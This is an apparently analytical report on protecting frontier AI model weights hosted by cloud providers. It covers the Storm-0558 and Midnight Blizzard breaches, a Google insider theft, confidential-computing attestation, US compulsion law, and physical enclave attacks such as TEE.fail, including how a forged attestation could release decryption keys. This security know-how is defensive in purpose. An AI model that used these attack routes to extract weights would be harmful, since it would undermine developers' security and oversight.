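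In September 2023, Microsoft said the most probable explanation was that a crash in the signing system had left the key in a diagnostic file, which was later moved to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a diagnostic file containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but didn't correct the public account until March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft told the Board the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw would misjudge their own risk.

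Storm-0558 had already broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had recently bought. The hackers had probably compromised the engineer's device before the sale. They looked for documents about Azure's management and identity systems. Microsoft suspects that this earlier intrusion led to the theft of the key, but has no direct evidence. It also found no evidence of a malicious insider and considers one unlikely. Whether the hackers took other keys remains unresolved.

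The case is therefore mainly evidence about state intruders. It also shows a problem with relying on a provider's management, though not that Microsoft's executives would steal from a customer. A developer that partly trusts its provider is counting on management to tell it promptly when something goes wrong. Microsoft's management left customers with a wrong explanation for six months, and told the Board that describing its thinking about a correction would disclose legally privileged information.

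### The Board's verdict

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It thought any one of the failures might have been understandable, but that together they showed Microsoft had given too little priority to security investment and risk management.

The most damaging part of the report is its comparison of Microsoft with other providers. Google was a victim of Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign that it later linked to at least one entity tied to Storm-0558. After the attack, Google rebuilt its identity system so that, where possible, a database records every token it issues, and a forged token would match no record. Google also replaces keys automatically where it can. AWS gives each user or role its own keys and derives from them narrower signing keys that can authorise only a specific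 action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair. Under these designs, one stolen key should give an attacker far less access than the stolen Microsoft key did.

The Board relied heavily on briefings from the companies for these descriptions, and it didn't investigate Google, AWS or Oracle as closely as it investigated Microsoft. Still, each key-handling practice it recommended was already in use by at least one major provider, so Microsoft couldn't say they were impractical.

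The report makes 25 recommendations, including that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan with dates for security reforms, and that the company consider putting security work ahead of new features. It also recommends that all providers replace keys automatically, limit what each key can open, store keys in isolated systems, and keep records of access to keys for at least two years after the keys expire. Customers should get security logs at no extra charge, including records of the provider's own access to their data. Those access records would also help a developer detect rogue staff at the provider, if the provider's management kept them honestly.

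The Board also found that existing government compliance rules did not consistently require sound handling of keys and tokens. This is a problem for a developer that chooses a provider by its security certifications. For SL4, for example, RAND recommends controls that match FedRAMP High, but in 2024 a provider could apparently meet such rules and still have serious weaknesses in its login system.

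### Microsoft's repairs

Microsoft responded mainly with the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme it announced in November 2023, before the Board finished its review. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

The programme has addressed the failures behind Storm-0558 fairly directly. By April 2025, according to SecurityWeek, Microsoft said it had moved all the token-signing keys for its consumer and business identity systems into hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that store and use keys) or protected virtual machines, and that the keys were replaced automatically. By November 2025, Microsoft was using standard software to check more than 94 percent of the business system's tokens within the company, which should make another validation flaw less likely. It had also split up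 many kinds of key so that each one gives access to less. Progress on logs was slower, with about 72 percent of services using the company's standard log format.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are close to completion and twelve that have made significant progress. Microsoft had 28 objectives in April 2025, so if the number is similar now, about ten are in none of these groups. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) says the company has isolated 98.7 percent of the credentials that could let an intruder cross from one part of its systems to another.

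Microsoft made these measurements itself, and percentages can hide the most dangerous exceptions. The 2016 key, for example, was a single key left over in a system that Microsoft had planned to modernise.

Opinions of the programme differ. Rob Joyce, who served on the Board while director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, praised Microsoft's "significant effort" to replace old systems and improve basic security. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, an article on the technology site Thurrott, was sceptical of Microsoft's claim that the project was the largest of its kind in history, noting that the company hadn't halted development of its main products, as it had for an earlier security drive in the 2000s. The article still said Microsoft seemed sincere.

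### Midnight Blizzard

In January 2024, while the Board was still working on its review, Microsoft disclosed that hackers from another state had broken in. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US government attributes it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers accessed highly sensitive corporate email. In March, Microsoft added that they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems.

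The Midnight Blizzard breach was outside the scope of the Board's investigation, but the Board took it as a sign that Microsoft hadn't yet fixed its weaknesses. It affects the security of weights differently from Storm-0558. Source code could help an intruder find flaws in the software that separates customers, and internal email might reveal how a particular AI developer's machines are set up. Neither gives the intruder the weights, but both could make a later attack easier. The Board's short account doesn't suggest that Midnight Blizzard reached the hypervisors or the memory of customers' machines.

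### Would the same attack work on weights?

Storm-0558 stole email, which Microsoft's service is designed to show to anyone with a valid login, from almost anywhere. An AI developer can make its weights much less accessible than that. The table shows how far an intruder could get with a forged token for the developer's cloud administrator.

| State of the weights | What the forged token gives the intruder | What he still needs |
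|---|---|---|
| Stored, with encryption the provider handles automatically | A readable copy | A way past any network restrictions |
| Stored, with a key in the provider's key service | An encrypted copy, and probably the power to use the key or change its policy | A way past any separate approval for the key |
| In use on an ordinary virtual machine | Often the power to run commands on it or start a second copy of the model | A way to get the weights off the machine |
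| In use inside protected hardware | Control over when the machine runs | A flaw in the hardware, or the power to approve altered software |
| Stored, with customer-held keys | An encrypted copy | The key, unless the customer's key service accepts the provider's logins |

Stored weights are the closest match to the stolen email. Encryption in the provider's storage service helps against someone who steals a disk, but the service decrypts the file for any user who passes its authorisation check. A separate key service adds a step, but if it relies on the same identity system, an intruder with forged credentials can get past both, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example of the stolen administrator account.

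The 2016 key might not have been enough to reach model weights stored on Azure. The Board says the key could have given access to other Microsoft and third-party applications that accepted its signature, but doesn't say that Azure's storage or key services were among them. The risk to weights is that a future intruder steals a key that more services accept, or finds another validation flaw.

A forged login doesn't let an intruder read weights directly from a chip's memory while the model is in use. The intruder would have to use the control plane to do something an administrator could do, for example start a new virtual machine that loads the model and writes the weights to disk. Reading memory from the hypervisor would take a deeper breach of the provider than Storm-0558 demonstrated.

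Protected hardware can block the new-machine trick by releasing the key only to approved software, provided the intruder can't use the forged login to change the list of approved software. Customer-held keys have a similar weak point, because a forged token may also open the developer's own key service if staff log in to it through the provider's identity system.

The weights are also far larger than the stolen email. Even if the State Department's 60,000 emails had averaged a megabyte each, they would have totaled only 60 gigabytes. But an intruder might first copy the weights to another account at the same provider and then take them out slowly.

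Theft of weights might also be easier to detect than theft of email. Officials read email all day from many places, whereas only a few machines should ever load a frontier model's weights, so an alert on any other access would raise fewer false alarms. The developer would need to act quickly, because revoking a key, which stopped Storm-0558 from reading new emails in 2023, would not recover weights that had already been copied.

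Anthropic's 2025 policy covered untargeted state hacking but excluded targeted state hacking. If a state group broke into a hyperscaler and then chose a few dozen victims, including Anthropic, the attack would fit both categories.

### Other providers

The Board's evidence suggests that AWS and Google would not have been breached by the same route as Microsoft, since both had addressed the danger years earlier. But Google did so because it had been hacked, and good key handling doesn't protect a provider from every other kind of attack.

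Brackett (2026), in *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, notes that clouds built independently can share flaws because they use the same open-source software or similar designs. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which connects isolated programs to GPUs, that could let an attacker break out of that isolation. It affected customers regardless of which cloud they used, so changing provider wouldn't have removed it. A developer that rents whole machines is less exposed to such a flaw than one that shares them with other customers.

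Public records are a poor basis for comparing providers. The Board wanted providers to publish all their vulnerabilities, even those that customers don't need to fix. Microsoft and Google agreed in 2024 to publish the critical ones, but Brackett objects that this lets each company decide which vulnerabilities are critical. The Board praised the key handling of Oracle and other companies in 2024, but Brackett cites Oracle's communications about a 2025 incident as an example of how a provider can avoid being open with its customers.

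The intrusion mainly showed developers that a provider's size and reputation are weak evidence about any specific control. A developer would learn more by asking how many customers one signing key can affect, how often the provider replaces it, and whether the provider could detect a forged token by checking it against a record of tokens issued. Good answers suggest that a stolen key would do less damage, but the developer still has to plan for the possibility that the answers are wrong.

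### After the Board

The US government dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board in early 2025. The Board had recommended that the cybersecurity agency CISA check the major providers' practices every year and publish the results. House Democrats said in September 2026 that CISA had lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, since January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*.

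Members of Congress have proposed two replacements for the original Board. Senator Edward Markey's bill, introduced in September 2026, would create an independent five-member board that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The original Board depended on voluntary cooperation, which Microsoft gave but another provider might not. A House bill introduced on 18 November would put a new board with no regulatory or enforcement authority inside CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

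Neither bill had become law when it was reported. A developer affected by the next breach of a hyperscaler may therefore have to rely largely on the hyperscaler's own account of what happened to the developer's weights.

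## Can technical controls keep the provider away from the weights?

Technical controls can keep most of a cloud provider's employees away from model weights, and they make a state intruder's job much harder. They protect less against the provider's management, which controls the data center and sometimes the design of the chips.

### What an insider took from Google

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. He took more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a network card that Google also uses in its cloud products.

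Soon after he started, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and he later founded his own. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors also said he had an intern use his badge at Google while he promoted his company in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

A jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day short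 of twelve months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, although the standard range was zero to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

Ding's theft shows that an employee of a hyperscaler can copy some of its most valuable secrets for almost a year and still have them months later. But he took his employer's own documents, which fit easily on a laptop, so the case doesn't show that a Google engineer could open a cloud customer's weights. Moving the files from one part of Google to another may also have attracted less attention than sending them outside.

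His lawyers argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could open much of the material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury didn't accept this as a defence, but if it was true, Google was relying on the honesty of a great many people, and a cloud customer should want much tighter limits on who can reach its weights.

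### Removing operator access

AWS designed its Nitro System to prevent its own staff from accessing customers' data. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists seven claims about the design, including that the machines run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

AWS hired NCC Group to check these claims. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the firm's report, concludes that the design fully supports all seven. An AWS operator who needs to work on a host gets a short-lived credential for certain machines and commands only. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period. AWS has no emergency procedure for switching the protections off. A malicious operator could still do some damage, but only about as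 much as a small hardware failure.

This protects strongly against someone like Ding, who used the access his job gave him, because an AWS technician's job gives no access to customers' memory.

The review was narrower than AWS's summary suggests. NCC Group interviewed Nitro's engineers and read design documents, but it ran no hands-on tests and couldn't confirm that AWS had built what the documents described. It also didn't assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards or the physical security of the data centres, so the review gives developers almost no evidence about whether Nitro would withstand a technician physically probing the hardware.

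Redford and Kuan also give no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether AWS makes them voluntarily or under compulsion. That caveat applies to the two attackers Nitro is worst at stopping, AWS's own management and a government that compels the company.

AWS has since filled one of the gaps. A 2026 AWS presentation lists a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, with formally verified isolation between virtual machines. Formal verification mathematically proves that a program meets its specification, which is much stronger evidence than an interview. But the proof applies only to the code AWS analysed, and customers still have to trust AWS to run that code.

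### Approvals and logs

Other controls allow the provider's staff access, but only with the customer's permission. When a Microsoft engineer needs to see a customer's data to resolve a support case, Customer Lockbox for Azure sends the customer a request that they can refuse. Google's Access Approval works similarly, and a companion service logs what Google's staff do with the access.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends a similar rule for every system that develops, trains, hosts or deploys a frontier model, with access that is temporary and co-approved. Anthropic reported using this kind of access for its own weights in 2025. Lockbox and Access Approval apply the idea across two companies, so a rogue engineer can't just ask a friend on the same team to approve the request.

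However, the customer may not be a good judge of the provider's requests for access. If a model fails at three in the morning and the provider asks to inspect the machine, the developer's engineer on duty will probably agree, with little way of knowing whether the inspection is necessary.

These services also work only if the provider's staff request access through them. Someone who can read memory through the hypervisor doesn't have to. Microsoft doesn't apply Lockbox to legal demands or to emergencies outside its normal procedures, so the customer can't veto access in some of the cases where it would most want to.

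Logs are an even weaker barrier, though they may deter a technician who expects to be caught. AWS says customers of its managed Kubernetes service, which runs and coordinates programs across many machines, can see every action AWS staff take through the interface that controls a customer's cluster. But even with a perfect log, a developer may discover a theft only after its weights have been taken.

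### Keys outside the provider's reach

A developer can also keep the master key on its own hardware or with another company. Google's External Key Manager and AWS's External Key Store allow this for data in their clouds. The provider has to ask the outside system each time it needs to unlock a data key, and the developer can refuse.

This protects a stored file well while nobody is using it. But once the outside system approves a request, the provider's storage service normally receives the data key and decrypts the file itself. A malicious provider could keep a copy of either. Refusing the next request would stop the model from starting again on the provider's machines, but wouldn't affect the copy.

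Moving the keys to another company doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic object to any key service run by another party and protected only by software. With customer-held keys, the developer also has to release the keys only to a machine whose operator can't read them.

### How confidential computing releases the key

Confidential computing tries to meet that condition by keeping the weights in a protected region, or enclave, that even the hypervisor can't read. The enclave might be one program or a whole virtual machine. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights reach it in these steps:

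1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in the provider's storage.
2. The provider's machine starts the enclave. As each piece of software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. This is called measured boot.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation, a document that contains the fingerprints and the public key.
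4. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If they match, it locks the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave unlocks the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.
6. The weights go to the accelerators over an encrypted channel. A model that spans several accelerators also needs encryption on the links between them.

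The temporary keys are necessary because the provider's machine carries every message between the enclave and the key service. Without them, the provider could wait for a genuine attestation to pass the check and then read the data key in the developer's reply. The temporary keys keep the data key encrypted in transit, and the provider never has the private key needed to decrypt it. Replaying an old attestation fails for the same reason.

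An enclave's hardware can't protect the weights if the approved program running inside it sends them out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the program to be small and generic, with its source code open to both the developer and the provider. They also warn against letting one company build the final version alone, because the provider might add a hidden way to extract the weights. A reproducible build solves this by letting both companies compile the same source code and check that they get identical files.

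The developer also has to keep the list of approved software up to date. Suppose the developer finds a flaw in an enclave program and replaces the program, but leaves the old version on the list. A thief inside the provider could start the old version, which would still pass attestation, and exploit the flaw to get the weights.

### Which attackers the paper covers

*Confidential Inference Systems* uses a much broader threat model than Anthropic's 2025 security policy does. It assumes that an attacker fully controls everything outside the enclave, including the machine that hosts it, the network and the storage. The developer, the provider and the user each treat the other two as possible attackers. The possible attackers therefore clearly include the provider's executives, however "insider" is defined.

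For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when the model needs to load. A thief could then request the key only during those short periods. This would suit a model that loads once a month better than a popular chatbot, whose developer constantly starts and stops machines to match demand.

The paper does not commit Anthropic to using this design. It covers only inference and leaves out other ways a model could be stolen, such as from an insecure backup. It lists physical attacks and tampered components among the risks, but notes that some such risks may fall outside the threat model. It also adopts an industry group's definition, under which confidential computing aims to make an attack "not an economically or logically viable" option. That is a modest goal for weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, since a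 thief could spend a great deal on an attack and still profit.

Commercial pressure may help with adoption of these controls. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, argues that companies will build private AI clouds to protect users' conversations, and that the same enclaves can protect the weights. The post gives about 70 percent odds that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027. The argument seems sound about the hardware, but a service could protect conversations well and still load its weights with a key that the cloud provider controls, so developers would have to design for protecting both.

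### Who made the chip?

As with Cohere's product, a developer that uses the full design must still trust the chips, their firmware and the software build process. It also relies on the encryption algorithms, its own key service and the secret keys used to sign attestations.

The signing keys are the most sensitive of these. An attestation shows only that someone with a valid key signed a document. An attacker who gets such a key can forge an attestation for an enclave that doesn't exist, and the developer's key service will send the attacker the decryption key for the weights.

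On Intel and AMD processors, attestation relies on the chipmaker's keys, which the cloud provider doesn't control. An executive at Google or Microsoft who wanted to forge an attestation would need the chipmaker's help, a flaw in the chip or physical access to it. With the Nitro System, AWS designs the hardware, writes the hypervisor and signs the attestation itself. A Nitro attestation is useful evidence that the system hasn't been tampered with by a rogue technician or a state intruder who hasn't reached the signing systems, but it offers little more assurance against AWS's management than AWS's word.

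This doesn't make Nitro worse overall. A single company that controls every layer can remove operator access more thoroughly and can fix flaws without waiting for a chipmaker. A developer that trusts AWS's executives but not all its employees might reasonably prefer Nitro to an Intel enclave in a less careful company's data centre.

### Nvidia, Google and Amazon accelerators

Nvidia's H100 was its first GPU with built-in confidential computing. The GPU normally works with an enclave on the main processor, which decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that confidential computing on an H100 slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7 percent, and that the slowdown was close to zero for larger models and longer inputs. Most of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the GPU, so the slowdown is smaller when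 the GPU does more calculation per transfer.

Those tests used models far smaller than today's frontier models, which depend heavily on the links between GPUs. Nvidia added encryption for these links in its next generation, Blackwell, and claims it runs at nearly the same speed with the protection on. But Blackwell still relies on the main processor for isolation. Thiergart and colleagues point to a possible way around this, a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and the main processor doesn't have to be trusted.

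Google uses TPUs with enclaves in Private AI Compute, a service it announced in November 2025 to process its own users' data. This shows the hardware can support such a design, but it differs from offering an outside developer a TPU whose contents Google's management can't read, because Google makes the chip and runs the data center.

Amazon's Trainium chips rely on Nitro for isolation. In 2025 AWS introduced attestation for ordinary virtual machines, which lets a customer check the software on a whole machine before releasing a key to it. This resembles an approach that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, in which the entire virtual machine is the enclave and the accelerator sits inside it. They warn that data may travel from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted, and that a whole operating system gives an attacker more to exploit than one small program.

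Neither Google nor Amazon appears to have published an overhead figure for its own chips comparable to the one for Nvidia's H100. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from all three companies, so its weights are only as safe as the weakest of the three arrangements. A developer that uses one kind of chip has a simpler problem but less bargaining power with its suppliers.

### Three cheap attacks on protected memory

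In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the enclaves in Intel and AMD processors. Each attack used a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The attacker also needed control of the machine's software.

| Attack | Who ran it | Equipment cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | A team led by KU Leuven in Belgium | About $50 | Data inside Intel enclaves; a way past attestation on AMD processors |
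| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Signing keys on newer Intel machines, and secrets from AMD enclaves |

Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. A few weeks later, TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which current servers use, so a provider can no longer argue that newer memory makes its servers safe. TEE.fail also showed that the stolen keys undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, which relies on an enclave in the main processor. An attacker could make a customer believe that a model was running on a protected GPU when it had no protection.

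The attacks exploit a compromise in how the processors encrypt memory. Intel's original enclaves could detect if someone had altered or replayed the contents of memory, but they protected only around 100 megabytes. To protect hundreds of gigabytes at a reasonable speed, Intel and AMD adopted simpler encryption. It always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so someone watching the memory can learn from the repetitions. A frontier model needs the large enclaves, so its developer can't go back to the older design.

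Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. This position is defensible for a chipmaker because most customers worry about hackers and other tenants, and they rent from companies whose guards keep strangers away from the servers. For these customers, an attack that requires opening a server in a hyperscaler's data centre is unlikely.

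### When the suspect owns the building

The chipmakers' exclusion assumes that someone trustworthy controls the building, which a developer can't assume if its threat model includes the provider. These attacks are difficult for outsiders because they require access and control that the provider has in its normal business. The provider's management can choose the technician, schedule the repair, disable the cameras and install any software it likes outside the enclave.

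An attacker might be able to steal the weights without compromising the developer's machines. A signing key extracted from any genuine processor of the right type can be used to forge an attestation. Because the forgery would have a valid signature and the right fingerprints, the developer's key service would send the key that decrypts the weights to the attacker's own machine. The attacker would also need the encrypted file, which a cloud provider already stores.

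A developer can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from specific processors it has identified in advance. This would stop an outsider who buys a server and attacks it at home, but it works less well against the provider, which has the listed processors in its racks. The developer could inspect the machines itself, seal them and keep its own guards beside them, but it would then be paying for something close to the separate room that RAND requires at SL4.

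None of the three teams copied a frontier model from a working cluster, and they attacked only the main processor's memory, which sits on removable modules that are easy to reach. An accelerator's memory sits in the same package as the chip, where a $50 device can't be inserted. If an accelerator could receive encrypted weights directly, without involving the main processor, the attacks would lose most of their value. A thief would then have to attack the package itself, which would take more skill and much better equipment, though a hyperscaler that designs chips has both.

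### What each control stops

The table shows how well each control works against each of the four provider-side attackers. "Partly" means the control blocks the easier routes but leaves one the attacker could realistically use.

| Control | State intruder | Rogue staff | Management | Legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requests and logs | Little: he can avoid the official route | Partly: deters staff who use official tools | No | No |
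| No operator access, as in Nitro | Partly: he must breach the systems that build and sign the software | Mostly, apart from physical attacks | No: it can change the design | No, if the order can require a change |
| Customer-held keys without an enclave | Protects idle files, not running models | Same | Same | Same |
| Enclave on the provider's own chips, with customer-held keys | Mostly, unless he reaches the signing keys | Mostly, apart from physical attacks | Little: it controls the signing keys | Little, for the same reason |
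| Enclave on another company's chips, with customer-held keys | Mostly, unless he finds a flaw in the chip | Mostly, apart from physical attacks | Partly: it needs a physical attack or the chipmaker's help | Partly: the order must produce the same result |

These controls work best against rogue staff. A technician who can't log in, can't get the key and has only a few supervised minutes with the server has little chance of leaving with a frontier model. For a state intruder, a forged login like those Storm-0558 used would no longer be enough. The intruder would need to compromise a signing system or recruit someone inside the building.

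If the provider's management wants to steal the weights, an independent chipmaker makes the largest difference. The theft would then require people to open servers and attach equipment, whereas a few engineers could otherwise do it from their desks. More people would know about it, and some might refuse to help or might tell others. This obstacle is worthwhile, but a company that can design its own processors could certainly overcome it.

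These controls apply to a finished model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the weights normally exist unencrypted during training, and they leave the design of protected training to others. If a developer trains a model on a provider's ordinary machines and moves it into an enclave only once it is finished, the provider could have copied the weights at any point during the months of training.

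## Can a government make the provider hand over the weights?

An American court can order a cloud provider to hand over a customer's stored files, very probably including model weights. If the provider can't decrypt them, the government may need to force it to change its own systems, and whether the law allows that is unsettled.

Four federal laws matter most, and Congress wrote none of them with model weights in mind. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how criminal investigators get customers' data from technology companies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications through American companies. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that help carry out their other orders. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry to support national defence.

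| Power | Who receives the order | What it can demand | May the host tell the customer? | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act warrant | Communication, storage and computing services | Customers' content, if it is probably evidence of a crime | Yes, unless a court forbids it | The host can ask the court to cancel or narrow it; the customer often learns too late |
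| Section 702 directive | "Electronic communication service providers" | Information, facilities and assistance for collecting intelligence on foreigners abroad | No | The host can petition a secret court, then appeal |
| All Writs Act order | Any company closely enough connected to the case | Help in carrying out another court order | Yes, unless the court seals the order | Object in the same court, then appeal |
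| Defense Production Act order | Companies that can supply what national defence needs | Priority for government orders, and information | Usually, as the Act has no general secrecy rule | Sue, or refuse and fight enforcement |

### Warrants and data held abroad

A warrant requires probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime, so the government couldn't lawfully use one just to get a better model. But if prosecutors suspected a developer of training on stolen military files, the weights might be evidence.

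An American warrant can cover weights kept in another country. Microsoft refused to hand over emails it stored in Dublin, and an appeals court agreed with it in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. Under the Act, a provider must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it keeps the data. An American warrant can therefore require AWS to hand over weights that an American developer stores on rented machines in Frankfurt, which is one reason European governments want sovereign clouds.

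The CLOUD Act also lets providers object that an order would break foreign law. They can raise this objection only if the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and the foreign country has an agreement with Washington, as Britain and Australia do, so it can't help an American developer. These agreements also let the partner governments send orders directly to American providers, but the orders can't target American citizens or companies.

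A secrecy order can matter more to the developer than the warrant itself. Microsoft sued the government in 2016, saying that it had received 2,576 secrecy orders in 18 months and that about two thirds had no end date. The Justice Department then told prosecutors to seek secrecy for no more than a year in most cases. It also advises them to approach a business customer before its cloud provider, if that wouldn't harm the investigation. This advice helps a developer whose employee is under suspicion, but helps much less if the developer is the suspect. It is only policy, so a developer can't enforce it in court.

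### Do weights count as customer data?

The Stored Communications Act applies to more than email. The legal definition of "electronic communications" covers the transfer of "data, or intelligence of any nature", and the Act also covers files that customers send to a company for storage or processing. Uploading model weights to a cloud storage service roughly fits that description. The Act's wording also fits fairly well if the developer trained the model on the provider's machines, because it includes material created by processing what the customer sent.

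The Act's rule for storage companies fits less well when the host uses the weights to run its own service. The rule covers data held "solely" to provide storage or processing to the customer. AWS sells its own customers access to Claude through Bedrock, so it could argue that it holds those weights for another purpose.

That argument wouldn't help the developer much. If the weights fall outside the Act, prosecutors can still use an ordinary search warrant, and might try a subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause. The developer would also lose the protection of the Act's general ban on providers voluntarily giving customers' content to the government. No court appears to have published a ruling on model weights, so their classification remains open, but a court seems unlikely to decide that a file on AWS's disks is beyond the reach of any warrant.

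### Section 702 after its expiry

CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* explains that under Section 702, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves categories of intelligence and targeting procedures for up to a year. The government then chooses its targets without needing a warrant for each one, and American providers must help.

Section 702 forbids targeting anyone in the United States, or American citizens and companies anywhere, so the government can't lawfully use it to seek OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights. A foreign developer that rents American machines has no such protection, but the government would still have to argue that the developer's weights are foreign intelligence and that copying them counts as collecting communications. The first point would be easy to argue if the developer worked for a foreign army, and harder if it sold a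 chatbot. The second would stretch the program's normal use. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) describes orders for phone calls, internet traffic and communications from a specific address, none of which closely resembles a file of weights.

In 2024 Congress widened the definition of an "electronic communication service provider" from companies with access to communications to almost any service provider with access to equipment that may carry or store them. It exempted places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Congress made the change after the surveillance court ruled that one company, reportedly a data centre operator, was outside the old definition.

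The old definition already covered hyperscalers, so the change matters more to a developer that tries to avoid them. If the developer buys its own servers and leases space for them, the landlord may have access to the equipment and could receive a directive. The ban on American targets still applies, but a host that only rents out space is no longer clearly outside the law.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Collection has continued because the court approved another year of it in March. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that companies must still comply until that approval runs out.

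Not everyone was certain of this. Some telephone companies had warned that they might stop cooperating if the law lapsed (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears*, 2026), and Senator Chuck Grassley expected "high-stakes litigation" (Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*). But in November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced collection (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). Congress still hadn't renewed the law, and the court's approval ends on 17 March 2027.

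A provider can challenge a directive but is unlikely to win. Yahoo fought an order under the law that preceded Section 702 and lost in 2008, after the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. A developer can't easily judge its risk, because the court's interpretations of the law are often secret. Two senators complained in October that the administration had missed the legal deadline for releasing the court's March opinion, according to IBTimes UK.

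### Can a court order the provider to build a way in?

A warrant may be useless if the provider has designed its systems so that nobody can read the data. Prosecutors might then seek an order under the All Writs Act requiring the provider to help. In 1977, the Supreme Court allowed such an order against a telephone company because the company was closely connected to the matter, the burden on it was small, and investigators needed its help.

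The best-known test came in 2016, when a magistrate judge in California used the All Writs Act to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple objected that the government was forcing it to weaken its own product. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case. In a separate case, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to unlock a phone, finding that the Act couldn't give the government a power that Congress had considered but not granted.

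Neither ruling binds other courts, so nobody knows whether a judge could make AWS write an altered hypervisor that copies a customer's memory. AWS could argue that this would be a large burden and damage customers' trust in all its machines. Prosecutors could reply that AWS writes new hypervisor code all the time. The provider has a better argument if the change would take months of engineering than if an existing tool could do the job. A design like Nitro, which leaves out such tools, may therefore protect the weights legally as well as technically.

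### One order, two ways of keeping the key

Suppose prosecutors serve a warrant on a hyperscaler for an American developer's encrypted weights, along with a one-year secrecy order.

If the provider encrypts the file automatically and manages the key, it can decrypt the file and hand over a readable copy, and the developer hears nothing for a year. If the file depends on a master key in the provider's key service, and the developer wrote the policy controlling that key's use, the provider would have to override the policy. Prosecutors would call this retrieving data under the provider's control. The provider might respond that it had deliberately given up the ability to override the policy, an argument similar to Apple's.

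The government might also demand the keys themselves. In 2013 it ordered Lavabit, a small email company, to hand over the encryption keys that protected all its users' traffic, because it wanted one user's data. The founder resisted, a court held him in contempt, and he closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014, but mainly because he had failed to raise his objections properly, so the case did little to settle whether the government can demand such keys.

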